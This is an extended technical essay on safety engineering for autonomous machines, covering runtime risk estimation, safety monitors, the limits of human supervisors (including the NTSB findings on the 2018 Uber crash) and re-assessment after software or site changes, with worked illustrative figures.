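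Runtime assessment also considers how likely the worker is to reach in. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose that 5 in 100 passing workers reach in, and that 80 percent of them slow down first. Of the workers who just walk past, 10 percent slow down. If the software detects that a worker is slowing down, the chance that this worker will reach in is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

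If the worker keeps a steady pace, it is

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.012

The software then combines these chances with the severity of a contact. Suppose the designer accepts 10 painful bruises in every 10,000 passes.

| Arm speed | Speed at contact | Chance that contact causes a bruise | Bruises per 10,000 passes, steady worker | Bruises per 10,000 passes, slowing worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
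| 0.5 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 1% | 1 | 30 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 5% | 6 | 148 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 20% | 23 | 593 |

The arm is allowed to move at 0.8 metres per second beside a steady worker but only 0.5 beside one who is slowing down. About 86 percent of workers keep a steady pace, so the arm's average time to move one metre falls from 2.0 to about 1.35 seconds.

The extra speed causes some bruises. One passing worker in 100 reaches in without slowing down first, and one in 20 of those contacts causes a bruise. That is one bruise in 2,000 passes, or one every 200 hours if ten workers pass each hour. The fixed rule would have prevented all of these bruises, as long as its own measurements and assumptions were correct.

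A factory might reasonably want no more than one bruise in 100,000 passes. The arm could then move at 0.8 metres per second only if fewer than 2 in 10,000 steady walkers reached in. By the rule of three, showing this would take 15,000 steady passes with no reaches. In this workplace the true rate is 1.2 percent, so the arm would have to return to barely more than 0.5 metres per second, losing most of the gain.

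The limit also has to cover the total risk while a worker walks past. If the software recalculates 30 times in that time and allows risk up to the limit each time, the total could reach almost 30 times the limit.

### Using location without guessing intentions

A machine can often work faster if its software has better information about where people are, even without predicting what they intend. In *Dynamic and probabilistic safety zones for autonomous mobile robots operating near humans*, Saffre, Hildmann and colleagues (2024) simulated robots crossing an area 32 squares wide, half of it a pedestrian corridor. Under a fixed rule that robots always move at half speed in the corridor, a straight crossing takes about 48 time steps instead of 32, even when nobody is there.

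Under the dynamic rule, the robots keep their full speed but may not enter the three-by-three block of squares around each pedestrian. This lets a robot make up to 50% more trips when the corridor is empty. The rule could also protect someone walking outside the corridor, where a fixed zone would give no protection.

If a pedestrian's location update does not arrive, the system enlarges the blocked area to cover everywhere that person could have gone. Saffre and colleagues also considered letting robots enter squares where the person probably is not. This would save more time, but robots would sometimes enter a pedestrian's safety zone by mistake, and the researchers do not currently recommend it. It seems right to lift a restriction only when the data show that the area is empty. Doing so does not reduce safety if the data are correct, whereas the arm that speeds up beside a steady walker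 will eventually bruise somebody even with correct data.

Predictions can also go out of date. If someone moves a parts bin next to the arm, more passers-by will reach in, and the old 5 percent estimate will let the arm move too fast. Workers may also learn that the arm slows down whenever they slow down, and stop doing so to finish the job sooner. Neither change affects a fixed worst-case limit, because it already assumes that everyone reaches in.

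### A module that chooses the safeguard

De Koning's proposed safety reasoning module would run a loop like this above the machine's fixed safety functions. A conventional safety function has one trigger and one response, such as stopping the machine when somebody breaks a light curtain. The module would instead use AI or written rules to evaluate the situation from sensor data and decide which response is needed and when. Under de Koning's proposal, the ordinary safety functions would still carry out the response. This flexibility could help a harvester, because the safest action may be to hold the log, lower the crane or stop the saw, depending on what the machine is doing.

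*Technical design requirements of a safety reasoning module for run-time risk reduction* (De Koning, Minav and Ghabcheloo, 2025) works out what such a module would need for one of the harvester's tasks. After felling a tree, the harvester feeds the trunk through its harvesting head, and a supervisor in the cabin has an important role in inspecting it. The paper examines what would happen if the machine fed the trunk automatically.

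This case is difficult because the module has to protect the supervisor without taking away their ability to intervene when something goes wrong. The supervisor is in the cabin, close to a heavy log that the machine is moving by itself, so a failure could cause a serious injury and the module has to reduce the risk a great deal.

Tampere University's *Conceptual safety system could protect humans when working with automated machines* (2025) reports that the module would have to stop the process within half a second of detecting danger. At an assumed feeding speed of 4 metres per second, the log moves up to two metres in that time. In the two seconds the operator took to react in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, it would move eight metres. Tampere University also reports that many safety standards do not account for how hard it is for a person to intervene at such speeds.

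De Koning, Minav and Ghabcheloo, who proposed the module, concluded that existing hardware and software could not reduce the risk of log feeding enough while also meeting machine safety standards. This negative result is easier to believe because it counts against their own proposal. It comes from a design study, and nobody built the module, so there are no measured stopping times or detection rates.

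They still think the method could guide similar modules for other machines. That is plausible, since a slower process, or one with nobody in the cabin, would presumably need less risk reduction. But the result is a problem for the wider argument for managing surprises during work, because narrowing the operating conditions works badly for a machine like the harvester, and the proposed alternative isn't ready for it either.

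Even a module that stopped in time would first have to recognise the danger. Ertle tried to write risk rules general enough to stay valid in situations nobody had met, and accepted that the set might be incomplete. A general rule against releasing anything under tension while a person is within its reach would cover the storm-bent trunk. To apply it, the harvester would need a sensor that can detect the tension.

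### Clues from the surroundings

On open ground, the weather, the light and the shape of the land all affect how dangerous a situation is. Fraunhofer IESE's *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery in Unpredictable Terrain*, a white paper from a German software-engineering institute, describes the surroundings in six layers:

- the shape and condition of the ground
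- installations such as gates and warning panels
- temporary changes, such as a fallen tree across the path
- moving people, animals and machines
- weather and light
- digital information, such as maps

The software feeds such clues into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. It works like the calculation for the slowing worker, but with many more clues. The network estimates how likely a dangerous situation is, and the machine adjusts its safety settings to match.

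The white paper also proposes checking whether the machine still perceives its surroundings accurately. Like the detector that Munn and colleagues built for a humanoid, the software compares new sensor readings with its predictions. A person who suddenly vanishes from the data would count as a "surprise". If surprises are large and persistent, the machine carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre to reach a safe state.

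Fraunhofer IESE gives no test figures for the risk method on off-road machines, and the existing tests used road vehicles. Reich and Wellstein published an open-source version and demonstrated it in a driving simulator, where it estimated the risk that the vehicle in front would brake. Fraunhofer IESE and Hitachi tried the method on an autonomous shuttle bus, in simulation and in a closed test area. The original worst-case settings assumed that any pedestrian might suddenly move as fast as an Olympic champion, so the bus waited at the crossing every time it met a pedestrian. With more realistic settings, it no longer had to wait every time.

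The bus lost less time, but the institute reports no figures on near misses, so the test is weak evidence that the bus stayed as safe. Pedestrians at a crossing also behave more predictably than foresters clearing storm damage.

*ReSonAte* (2021) offers slightly better evidence that such estimates can track danger. It calculates the risk of a collision from how often threats occur and how well the safeguards work under current conditions. In a driving simulator, its estimates correlated strongly with the collisions that happened. But the developers also used simulation to measure how conditions affect the safeguards, so the result does not show that the estimates would be accurate on a real site.

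### Clues from the worker and the arm

Indoors, the worker's position and attention may be more useful than the weather for judging risk. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025) gives each moment three scores between 0 and 1.

The distance score is 1 when the person is at the minimum safe distance or closer. It falls exponentially as the person moves away and is 0 beyond the robot's reach. Three quarters of the speed score depends on how fast the robot is moving, and the remaining quarter on whether it is moving towards the person. The head score is 0 when the person faces the robot and rises to about 1 when they have turned 90 degrees away. The total is

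R = (distance score + speed score + 2 × head score) / 4

They tested this on two recordings of a robot handing over an object with the same movement. The worker paid attention in one recording, but stood closer and looked away in the other. The speed scores were nearly identical and peaked at about 0.55. The head score stayed near 0 for the attentive worker and was almost always at its maximum for the distracted one. The method can distinguish these two recordings, but two recordings cannot show how its scores relate to actual injuries.

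Very different risks can produce the same total. Suppose the arm is moving at full speed straight at a worker who is already within the minimum distance but is facing the arm. The total is (1 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 0.5. The total is also about 0.5 when the arm is moving slowly away from someone near the edge of its reach who is looking elsewhere, although the first worker is about to be hit and the second is probably fine. Katranis and colleagues warn against relying on a single value. The head score counts double only because it is the one score about the person, not because evidence shows that looking away doubles the danger.

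A method like this needs recordings of things going wrong. Plahl and colleagues collected some for *LiHRA*, the set of six staged scenes. It contains 4,431 laser scans taken about ten times a second, along with the positions of the person's head, shoulders and hands and the position, speed and torque of each robot joint. *LiHRA* also includes hazard scores from Katranis and colleagues' method and an estimate of contact force. To make this estimate, Plahl and colleagues' software predicts the torque each joint needs for the movement, subtracts it from the measured torque, and treats the difference as the force of something pushing on the arm.

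The collision produced a clear peak in the handover scene. The peak was less obvious in the other two collision scenes, partly because the arm gave way on impact and stopped before the force had built up. Even without a collision, the estimate was off by a few newtons because the calculation left out the weight of the gripper and any box it held. This error is small with a light box but could matter much more for a robot that chooses its own loads, because the software might register a heavy part as a collision or miss a real one.

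The force estimate shows how hard a contact is only once it has begun, so the robot needs the distance, speed and head scores to slow down before contact.

### Small slips before a fall

A humanoid robot's own balance may provide useful clues about risk. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, collected 126 events from publications, industrial reports and online videos, and identified 241 *precursors*, small deviations that came before a hazard. About 73 percent of the accidents involved at least two overlapping precursors within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The most common of the 12 accident types was a fall onto a person, with 18 events.

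Wen's formula turns precursors into an accident probability:

P = (1 − e^(−cq)) / (1 + e^(−a(m − b)))

Here m is the number of different precursors in a short period, and q is how often precursors occurred in that period. The settings are a = 1.6, b = 2 and c = 1.2. The robot's "trust" in its own stability is 1 − P. If that value falls below 0.3, the robot cancels its next step, spreads its arms, stiffens its foot contact and locks its balance.

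The only test was one simulated fall.

| Time | New precursor | P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A foot slips slightly | 0.12 |
| 0.48 s | The torso turns sharply | 0.45 |
| 1.12 s | The centre of mass moves too far sideways | 0.81 |

In the simulation, the robot recovered and did not touch the operator. Wen presents this as a demonstration of the idea and claims no experimental validation.

The response starts very late because trust drops below 0.3 only at the third precursor, when the centre of mass has already passed the stability margin. A threshold of 0.6 would trigger the response 0.64 seconds earlier, at the second precursor, but would cause more false alarms.

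The events were chosen for their hazards, so the data do not show how often a foot slips without causing an accident. If P were a true probability and a humanoid's foot slipped once a minute, the 0.12 would mean about seven accidents an hour. The formula is better understood as a warning score, and it could be useful as one once someone has compared it with long recordings of ordinary walking.

### A proof about the monitor

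Programmers can also make mistakes when they turn a risk rule into software. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, wrote a small monitor in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs about a program. The monitor receives the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed, the contact force, the robot's operating mode, and whether a person or an emergency signal is present. It compares these with four preset thresholds and assigns one of four risk levels.

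| Risk level | What leads to it | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nobody is too close and no limit is exceeded | Continue |
| Warning | A person is inside the warning distance, or the robot is too fast | Reduce speed |
| Danger | A person is inside the stopping distance, or the contact force is too high | Protective stop |
| Emergency | There is an emergency signal | Emergency stop |

If several conditions apply, the monitor uses the most serious one. Rashid proved that the monitor never selects an action that its policy forbids for the current risk level, and that it lets the robot continue unrestricted only when the level is "safe". It always selects the mildest action the policy allows, so it does not stop the robot when slowing down would satisfy the policy. The monitor gave the expected level and action in each of seven example situations.

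The proofs cover only the monitor's logic. If the sensors miss a crouching worker and report that nobody is present, and no other limit is exceeded, the monitor classifies the situation as safe and lets the robot continue, which is consistent with the proofs. The proofs also hold for every possible set of thresholds, including absurd ones. If an engineer types a stopping distance of 0.14 metres instead of 1.4, the robot may hit someone even though every theorem is still true.

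Rashid acknowledges that the proof does not cover how the sensor readings are obtained, and that whoever installs the monitor must validate the thresholds. Nobody has yet connected the monitor to a real robot or live sensors. It assesses each moment separately, so it cannot predict that somebody is about to reach in.

The proofs add fairly little to careful testing for a monitor this simple. Three distance zones and four yes-or-no conditions make 48 combinations, and an engineer could test them all in an afternoon. Proofs would be more valuable for a monitor that weighs probabilities or plans several seconds ahead, because nobody could test every case. Rashid plans extensions of that kind, which will need new proofs.

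### When the check shares the machine's blind spot

The main objection to runtime risk assessment is that it may rely on the same perception as the decision it checks. In the design Schneider and colleagues describe, one perception system supplies both the machine's normal control software and the risk estimate. If that system mistakes a crouching worker for a box, even a perfect risk calculation will not protect the worker, because the machine will still pass at the speed the planner chose for a box.

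This is an extreme case of common-cause failure, because the check misses everyone the planner misses. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends that assessors model such dependence explicitly.

One reply is to give the risk estimate different sensors from the planner's. It might use laser ranging while the planner uses cameras, or workers might wear radio tags. A tag transmits a worker's location whether the worker is crouching or standing, but tags can't locate a visitor who isn't wearing one. Some people are hard to detect with several kinds of sensor, and Saffre and colleagues give the examples of people leaning against a wall or lying on the ground.

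Another option is to assume the worst whenever the data are poor. Schneider and colleagues suggest rating the risk as high when perception is uncertain, much as Saffre and colleagues enlarge the blocked area around a pedestrian the system has lost track of. This can quickly close a large area to the machine. Someone who walks at 1.6 metres per second could be anywhere within 8 square metres after one second without an update, and within 72 square metres after three. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that measured uncertainty is often so high that the machine would react too frequently, though combining measurements from several moments can reduce the problem.

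Assuming the worst also works only if the software detects that something is missing. In Saffre and colleagues' study, the system always detects when a simulated pedestrian goes missing. But if the software labels a worker as a box with high confidence, it does not register the worker as missing, so the error does not make the machine more cautious.

The strongest protection is a fixed safety layer that sits beneath the risk estimate and has its own simple sensors. Schneider and colleagues want this layer to be responsible for safety, with the risk estimate ideally working well enough that the layer rarely has to act.

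But a fixed safety layer removes much of the appeal of runtime assessment. If the layer limits the robot arm to 0.5 metres per second whenever somebody is 0.9 metres away, no estimate of the worker's intentions can raise the speed to 0.8 metres per second. Loosening the limit to allow the higher speed makes people's safety depend on the estimate again. A workable division would be for the fixed layer to prevent serious injuries and for the estimate to help reduce bruises and unnecessary stops. For a light arm, the fixed limit could then be fairly generous, because even a wrong estimate would do little harm.

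On present evidence, designers should use runtime assessment to make machines more cautious, and should relax a fixed limit only where independent sensors with a known failure rate confirm that nobody is there. This approach works poorly for the harvester. According to Tampere University, de Koning concluded that such machines still need human oversight for now.

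## What a human supervisor can be relied on to do

Designers often count on a person to step in if the software fails. Chambers's hazard worksheet for the small driverless flatbed lists remote override, emergency stop buttons and human supervision among the existing safeguards. *Levels of Autonomy for Non-Road Equipment* (2025), from AEM, a North American trade group for equipment makers, defines a level at which automated functions run within set conditions while an operator actively supervises, on the machine or remotely. A remote supervisor may be watching several machines at once.

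Car designers have long relied on drivers in the same way. *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) calls human control "a primary basis for hazard mitigation" and argues that engineers must re-examine it once a person and software share the driving. A driver who has done nothing for an hour may not correct a skid as quickly as one with both hands on the wheel.

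### Five steps before a collision

To prevent an accident, a supervisor has to notice the danger, understand it, decide what to do and do it. The machine then has to respond. All of this has to happen before anyone is hurt.

Suppose the factory vehicle is travelling at 1.5 metres per second, and its software has misclassified a crouching worker six metres ahead as empty floor. The vehicle will hit the worker in four seconds unless it brakes. It needs one second and 75 centimetres to stop, so it has to start braking within 3.5 seconds. A remote supervisor is watching through a camera. The times in the table are illustrative.

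| Step | Supervisor watching this vehicle | Supervisor looking at another vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| The picture arrives | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Notices the worker | 1.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Understands that the vehicle will not stop | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Decides to stop it | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Presses the button | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| The command reaches the vehicle | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| **Braking begins after** | **3.4 s** | **5.4 s** |

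The attentive supervisor stops the vehicle 15 centimetres from the worker. The other one presses the button more than a second after the collision.

Even an attentive supervisor needs time to recognize danger. The vehicle normally yields to people, so a supervisor who sees a worker ahead has no reason to act until the vehicle clearly isn't slowing down. Remote work can also add steps. The experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describe an operator who waits, receives a notification, confirms it and connects to the vehicle before assessing the situation, a process that works when the vehicle has already stopped.

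Chambers gives the remote override a 0.1 chance of failing when needed. Suppose that each of the four human steps succeeds in time in 95 percent of the emergencies that get that far, and that the machine obeys 99 percent of the time. The chance of a successful intervention is then

0.95⁴ × 0.99 ≈ 0.81

so the supervisor fails about one time in five. To get the failure rate down to one in ten, each human step would have to succeed almost 98 percent of the time. An emergency stop button that depends on the same person doesn't add a second layer, for the reasons given earlier about dependence between safeguards.

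### How long people take

Most measurements of how quickly people take over from automation come from cars. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on drivers who take back control. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis they cite, which covers 520 cases from the literature, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Four vehicle manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers, and their individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

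An average is a poor guide for safety because the slowest people take much longer. In one urgent simulated situation, young drivers who were talking on the phone in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average to begin taking over, with a standard deviation of 1.24. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, and a log-normal distribution is a common fit. If it holds here, about 33 percent of the drivers had not begun to act after four seconds, 13 percent after five and 5 percent after six. Limiting the chance of failure to 0.1 would require allowing these drivers 5.3 seconds, and limiting it to 0.01 would require 7.5 seconds. These times cover only the start of the response, by people who were sitting at the wheel and had just received a warning.

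Researchers who study cars can give people several seconds of warning. In a Dutch simulator experiment, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the warning came seven seconds before a collision at 100 kilometres per hour, when the obstacle was almost 200 metres away. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) tested warnings of 4, 8 and 12 seconds. A worker half a metre from a robot arm approaching at 1 metre per second has half a second before it reaches them, less than the shortest average in the review.

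### Supervising a robot while doing something else

Two recent Australian studies used robots. In the first, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised Spot, a four-legged robot, as it explored a real outdoor site. Each person did three ten-minute sessions while also checking whether the robot had labelled objects correctly in its photographs. In one session, the robot never asked for help. In another, it asked according to fixed rules, for example after moving less than four centimetres in 12 seconds. In the third, a learned component controlled when it asked, based on how well the robot was likely to do alone and how useful help would likely be.

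| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | n/a | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | n/a | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Alerts reduced the supervisors' workload, and the learned alerts reduced it most. Under the fixed rule, a stuck robot took about 26 seconds to start making progress again. The difference between this and the other recovery time could be chance. Either time is fine for a robot that is stuck but far too long for one that is about to hit somebody.

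About half of the fixed-rule alerts led to no useful help, which shows that sending an alert doesn't guarantee an effective response. This figure can't be taken as a supervisor's failure rate in an emergency, because participants could decide that the robot needed no help.

The learned alerts would need different training before being used for safety. Jiang and colleagues rewarded the software for the area explored, and it learned to request help mainly when help was likely to be useful. Software trained this way might not issue a safety alert in situations where earlier interventions had come too late, even though those are the situations in which the machine most needs to stop by itself.

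Participants mostly stepped in when they saw the robot stop, slow down or go back over the same ground. A vehicle that drives steadily towards a crouching worker shows none of these signs.

The other study, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), looked at the effect of experience. Twenty-seven people supervised a simulated robot in four tunnels, and each could intervene once per tunnel. Everyone watched the same recording until they intervened, so the researchers could compare their timing directly. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who waited until closer to the robot's failure. The researchers think people who know how a robot behaves give it more time to recover.

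This patience is sensible when the worst outcome is a stuck robot, but near people it would use up seconds the supervisor needs. An experienced supervisor might therefore be slower than a new one to stop a dangerous machine, although the study didn't test this and had only five experienced participants. Novices aren't a safe choice either, because they ignored a robot's reports of its own confidence in work by Conlon and colleagues that the study cites.

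### A supervisor who was not watching

In these experiments the robots got into trouble every few minutes, but supervisors of a good machine may wait weeks for something to go wrong. The best-documented example of what can happen then is a road accident. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, while an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The official investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last seconds before the crash.

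| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The software detects the woman, but it never classifies her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 s | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver would normally have her in view |
| About 2 s | Last chance to stop the car in time with full braking |
| 1.2 s | The software determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
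| 0.02 s | The operator begins to steer |

According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the operator could do almost nothing. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from the manufacturers' reports, which would have left 0.06 seconds before impact.

Uber had designed the software to delay hard braking by one second so that the operator could take control, and not to brake at all in an emergency if braking could only soften the crash. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking during tests. The operator was effectively the last safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the 19-minute trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. Someone who looks away for a third of the time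 could miss about a third of the hazards that last only a moment, however quick their reactions. That is more than three times the failure rate Chambers gave the remote override.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against *automation complacency*, which is poor monitoring of an automated system, typically because it rarely fails. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Research the NTSB reviewed found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so a supervisor can become less likely to notice a failure as the AI improves.

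Blame for the crash extends beyond one employee. About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. The NTSB also found inattention and overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes, in Florida and California. After the Uber crash, the company brought back the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed a camera that sends an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds. These changes are reasonable, but the second operator is not fully independent of the first, because both sit in the same car and see the same uneventful road.

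### Rating controllability in five levels

De Koning and three colleagues want designers to account for these human limits from the start. They define *controllability* as the ability to prevent harm in particular events through the machine's own timely reactions and the supervisor's intervention. In de Koning's summary of the method, a designer assigns one of five levels based on two factors. *Machine awareness of the hazard* ranges from full awareness to none. *Degree of decision making* is the machine's ability to respond appropriately, judged against human reaction times. The level then guides design and testing, including decisions about where a person has to stay involved.

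The summary doesn't define each of the five levels, but an example can show how the two factors work together. An automated harvester that needs one metre to stop is reversing at 1 metre per second towards a forester kneeling in the undergrowth.

| What the harvester detects | What it can do alone | Time left before it must brake | What the supervisor can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, at 8 metres | Stop | 7 s | A backup |
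| Something unclear, at 8 metres | Send an alert | 7 s | Probably a stop in time |
| Something unclear, at 3 metres | Send an alert | 2 s | Very little |
| Nothing | Nothing | No warning | A stop, if already watching |

If supervisors reacted like the drivers on the phone, about 98 percent would have begun to act within seven seconds, but only about 5 percent within two. The harvester can respond equally well in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how early it detects the forester.

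This is an improvement on writing "operator can intervene", because the designer has to work out when the supervisor would learn of the danger and how much time would be left. De Koning acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that the ratings lead to safer machines. The method is also hard to apply to unforeseen situations, since a designer can't rate the machine's awareness of a hazard that isn't on the list. The cautious choice is to assume the bottom row of the table for such hazards and count no risk reduction from the supervisor.

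### The worker beside the machine

A designer may also count on the person standing next to the machine to avoid the danger. Under ISO 13849-1, the required performance level is lower if that person could do so.

People can get out of the way much more easily if they know where the machine is about to go. Workers soon learn the movements of an arm that repeats a fixed program, but an arm with a learned component may change its movements after weeks of doing the same thing. Suppose it has swung left after each of the last 50 screws. The worker probably stopped looking long before the fiftieth, but by the rule of three, this record is compatible with the arm swinging right as often as 6 percent of the time, or 30 times in a shift of 500 screws.

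When the arm swings right at 1 metre per second, it reaches a worker half a metre away in half a second. At a quarter of that speed, it takes two seconds. Designers should therefore assume that workers will find it hard to avoid injury from an adaptive machine, unless the machine is slow or clearly signals each movement in advance.

People also adapt their behaviour. Workers step in front of the factory vehicle, and mine drivers expect a driverless truck to follow existing wheel tracks. Similarly, people in the tunnel study who knew more about robots gave the robot more leeway. Hassall and colleagues list a 2015 mining accident in which a driverless haul truck collided with a water cart and slightly injured its driver.

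Such habits usually work, so people have good reason to keep them. They become dangerous when the machine changes and nobody tells the people around it. Retraining the vehicle's planner to yield less often might endanger a worker who has stepped in front of the vehicle every day for a year, even if a newcomer who keeps a distance would be safe. The size of this effect is uncertain because people in the robot studies above were observed for well under a day, not for months.

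### Giving people the slower decisions

De Koning's research supports human oversight for now but also gives a reason to distrust it. According to Tampere University, she found that people struggle to monitor complex automated systems for long periods, which can make them less alert, slow their reactions and cause psychological fatigue.

People are good at judging a strange situation when they have a minute to think, but they are unreliable at braking in an emergency. *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery* (Wolf, 2024) argues that developers cannot consider every important situation off the road, whereas people are extremely good at adapting to unforeseen events. The Uber crash doesn't contradict this, because the operator could easily have recognised a woman with a bicycle but wasn't looking.

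The most useful human decision about the harvester may come before it starts work. A forester who walks through the stand after a storm can see the bent trunks and keep the machine out. Malm, Tiusanen and colleagues (2022) note in *Safety risk sources of autonomous mobile machines* that some risks exist in both manual and autonomous machines, but that a human presence can change the outcome. A remote supervisor, for example, might not hear the wood creak.

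Once work has begun, the machine should reach a safe state before asking for help. De Koning takes a similar view in an earlier Tampere University article, which says that a machine "must become capable of safely managing its own behaviour". In the example above, the harvester could stop for anything it cannot identify and let the supervisor decide whether to continue. A slow answer then delays the work instead of putting the forester at risk. This doesn't help when the harvester detects nothing or when stopping is itself dangerous. If the harvester asks too often, the supervisor may start to approve every request out of habit.

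When a person has to react quickly, lower speed gives them more time. Halving the factory vehicle's speed would give the remote supervisor 7.7 seconds to begin braking instead of 3.5. Earlier warnings also help, but Liang and colleagues found that outcomes get worse when the warning comes unnecessarily early, and drivers may mistake a very early one for a false alarm. They suggest predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a buffer, but say this needs further investigation.

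Supervisors also need few enough machines. With the learned alerts, the Spot robot spent about 20 percent of each session between an alert and recovery. If one person supervised three such robots, the chance that at least one of the other two was already waiting when the third asked for help would be

1 − 0.8² = 0.36

With the fixed-rule alerts, it would be about 64 percent. Factory vehicles should need help far less often. But even if each needs only one minute of help per hour, a supervisor of 20 vehicles has about a 27 percent chance of being busy with one when another needs help. These figures assume that the machines get into trouble independently, so a power cut or a sudden change in lighting that affects the whole fleet would be much worse.

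An employer can also test its supervisors by staging harmless emergencies without warning and recording who responds in time. By the rule of three, it takes about 30 tests without a miss to support the 0.1 in Chambers's calculation. The tests have to be rare, because frequent ones would keep supervisors more alert than they are in ordinary work. At one a week, 30 tests of a single supervisor would take about seven months.

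## Revising the assessment after changes and accidents

Thirty tests of a supervisor measure how that person performs with a particular machine at a particular site. If the manufacturer updates the machine's software a month later, some of the results may no longer apply. Changes can also invalidate any other evidence in a risk assessment, so after each one somebody has to decide which evidence is still valid and which work to repeat.

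### Four kinds of change

Suppose the factory vehicle passed its assessment a year ago. Four kinds of change could have made the assessment out of date since then.

| Change | Example | Evidence that still holds | Work to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site changes | Someone moves the racks | Failure rates of the scanner and brakes; software tests on people and objects the vehicle still meets | Blind corners, room to step aside, how often people cross, stopping distance if the floor is different |
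| The data drift | The lighting slowly turns colder | Fixed speed limits; the laser scanner's detection rate, if light does not affect it | How often the camera software misses people; alarm thresholds |
| The maker installs a new model | A retrained planner | The floor plan; tests of any safety layer the update did not touch | Tests of the new model, simulation searches, failure-free hours, alarm thresholds, workers' training |
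| The machine learns on the job | The vehicle finds a quicker route | Only what is true of any behaviour the fixed limits allow | Everything that depends on the learned behaviour, each time it changes |

Conditions at a site can change within an hour. In March 2019, two driverless haul trucks collided at an Australian mine after heavy rain had made the road slick, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*. The loaded truck was moving at 27 kilometres per hour. If rain lowers a road's friction from 0.5 to 0.2 (illustrative values), a truck at that speed needs about 14 metres to stop instead of 6. The rain therefore invalidated any stopping distance measured on dry ground, though earlier tests of the trucks' sensors remained valid.

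Retraining a machine's model affects its decisions and also changes the features that an unfamiliarity detector such as Seligmann and colleagues' relies on. Engineers then have to record those features again and reset the detector's threshold, and somebody has to tell the workers that the model has changed.

A site can reuse old evidence only if it knows what the update changed. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024) report in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* that mines put considerable effort into testing updates before installing them, partly because manufacturers give them little information about the changes. A mine that doesn't know which functions an update touched has to retest all of them or accept the risk that an untested one has changed. A large enough change can also have legal consequences for whoever makes it.

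### Measuring drift

In Negri's warehouse example, slowly changing light made the perception software less accurate without setting off an alarm. The mixture of images had changed, but an unfamiliarity detector checks one image at a time, and each image may have looked ordinary.

The *population stability index* measures how far a mixture has moved. Engineers sort the images from the original assessment into groups and record each group's share, then do the same with recent images. For each group they calculate

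(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

and add up the results. The index is 0 if nothing has changed, and both growing and shrinking groups push it up. The figures in the table are illustrative. The last column assumes that the vehicle misses 1 person in 50 in cold light and 1 in 1,000 otherwise.

| | Warm light | Neutral light | Cold light | Index | People missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
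| Assessment | 30% | 50% | 20% | | 4.8 |
| Month 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.02 | 5.8 |
| Month 2 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.08 | 6.7 |
| Month 3 | 10% | 45% | 45% | 0.43 | 9.6 |

Banks use the index to check whether loan applicants still resemble the ones their models learned from. A common rule of thumb is to investigate when the index exceeds 0.1 and act when it exceeds 0.25. Under that rule, the factory would do nothing until month 3, when the vehicle was already missing twice as many people as before.

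It makes more sense to work backwards from the harm. If the assessment allows at most 6 missed people per 1,000, and c is the share of images in cold light, the limit is reached when

20c + 1 × (1 − c) = 6

which gives c ≈ 0.26. The alarm should therefore go off when cold light passes 26 percent of the images, during month 2. This needs a trustworthy figure for misses in cold light, so the developer has to test in cold light before the light changes.

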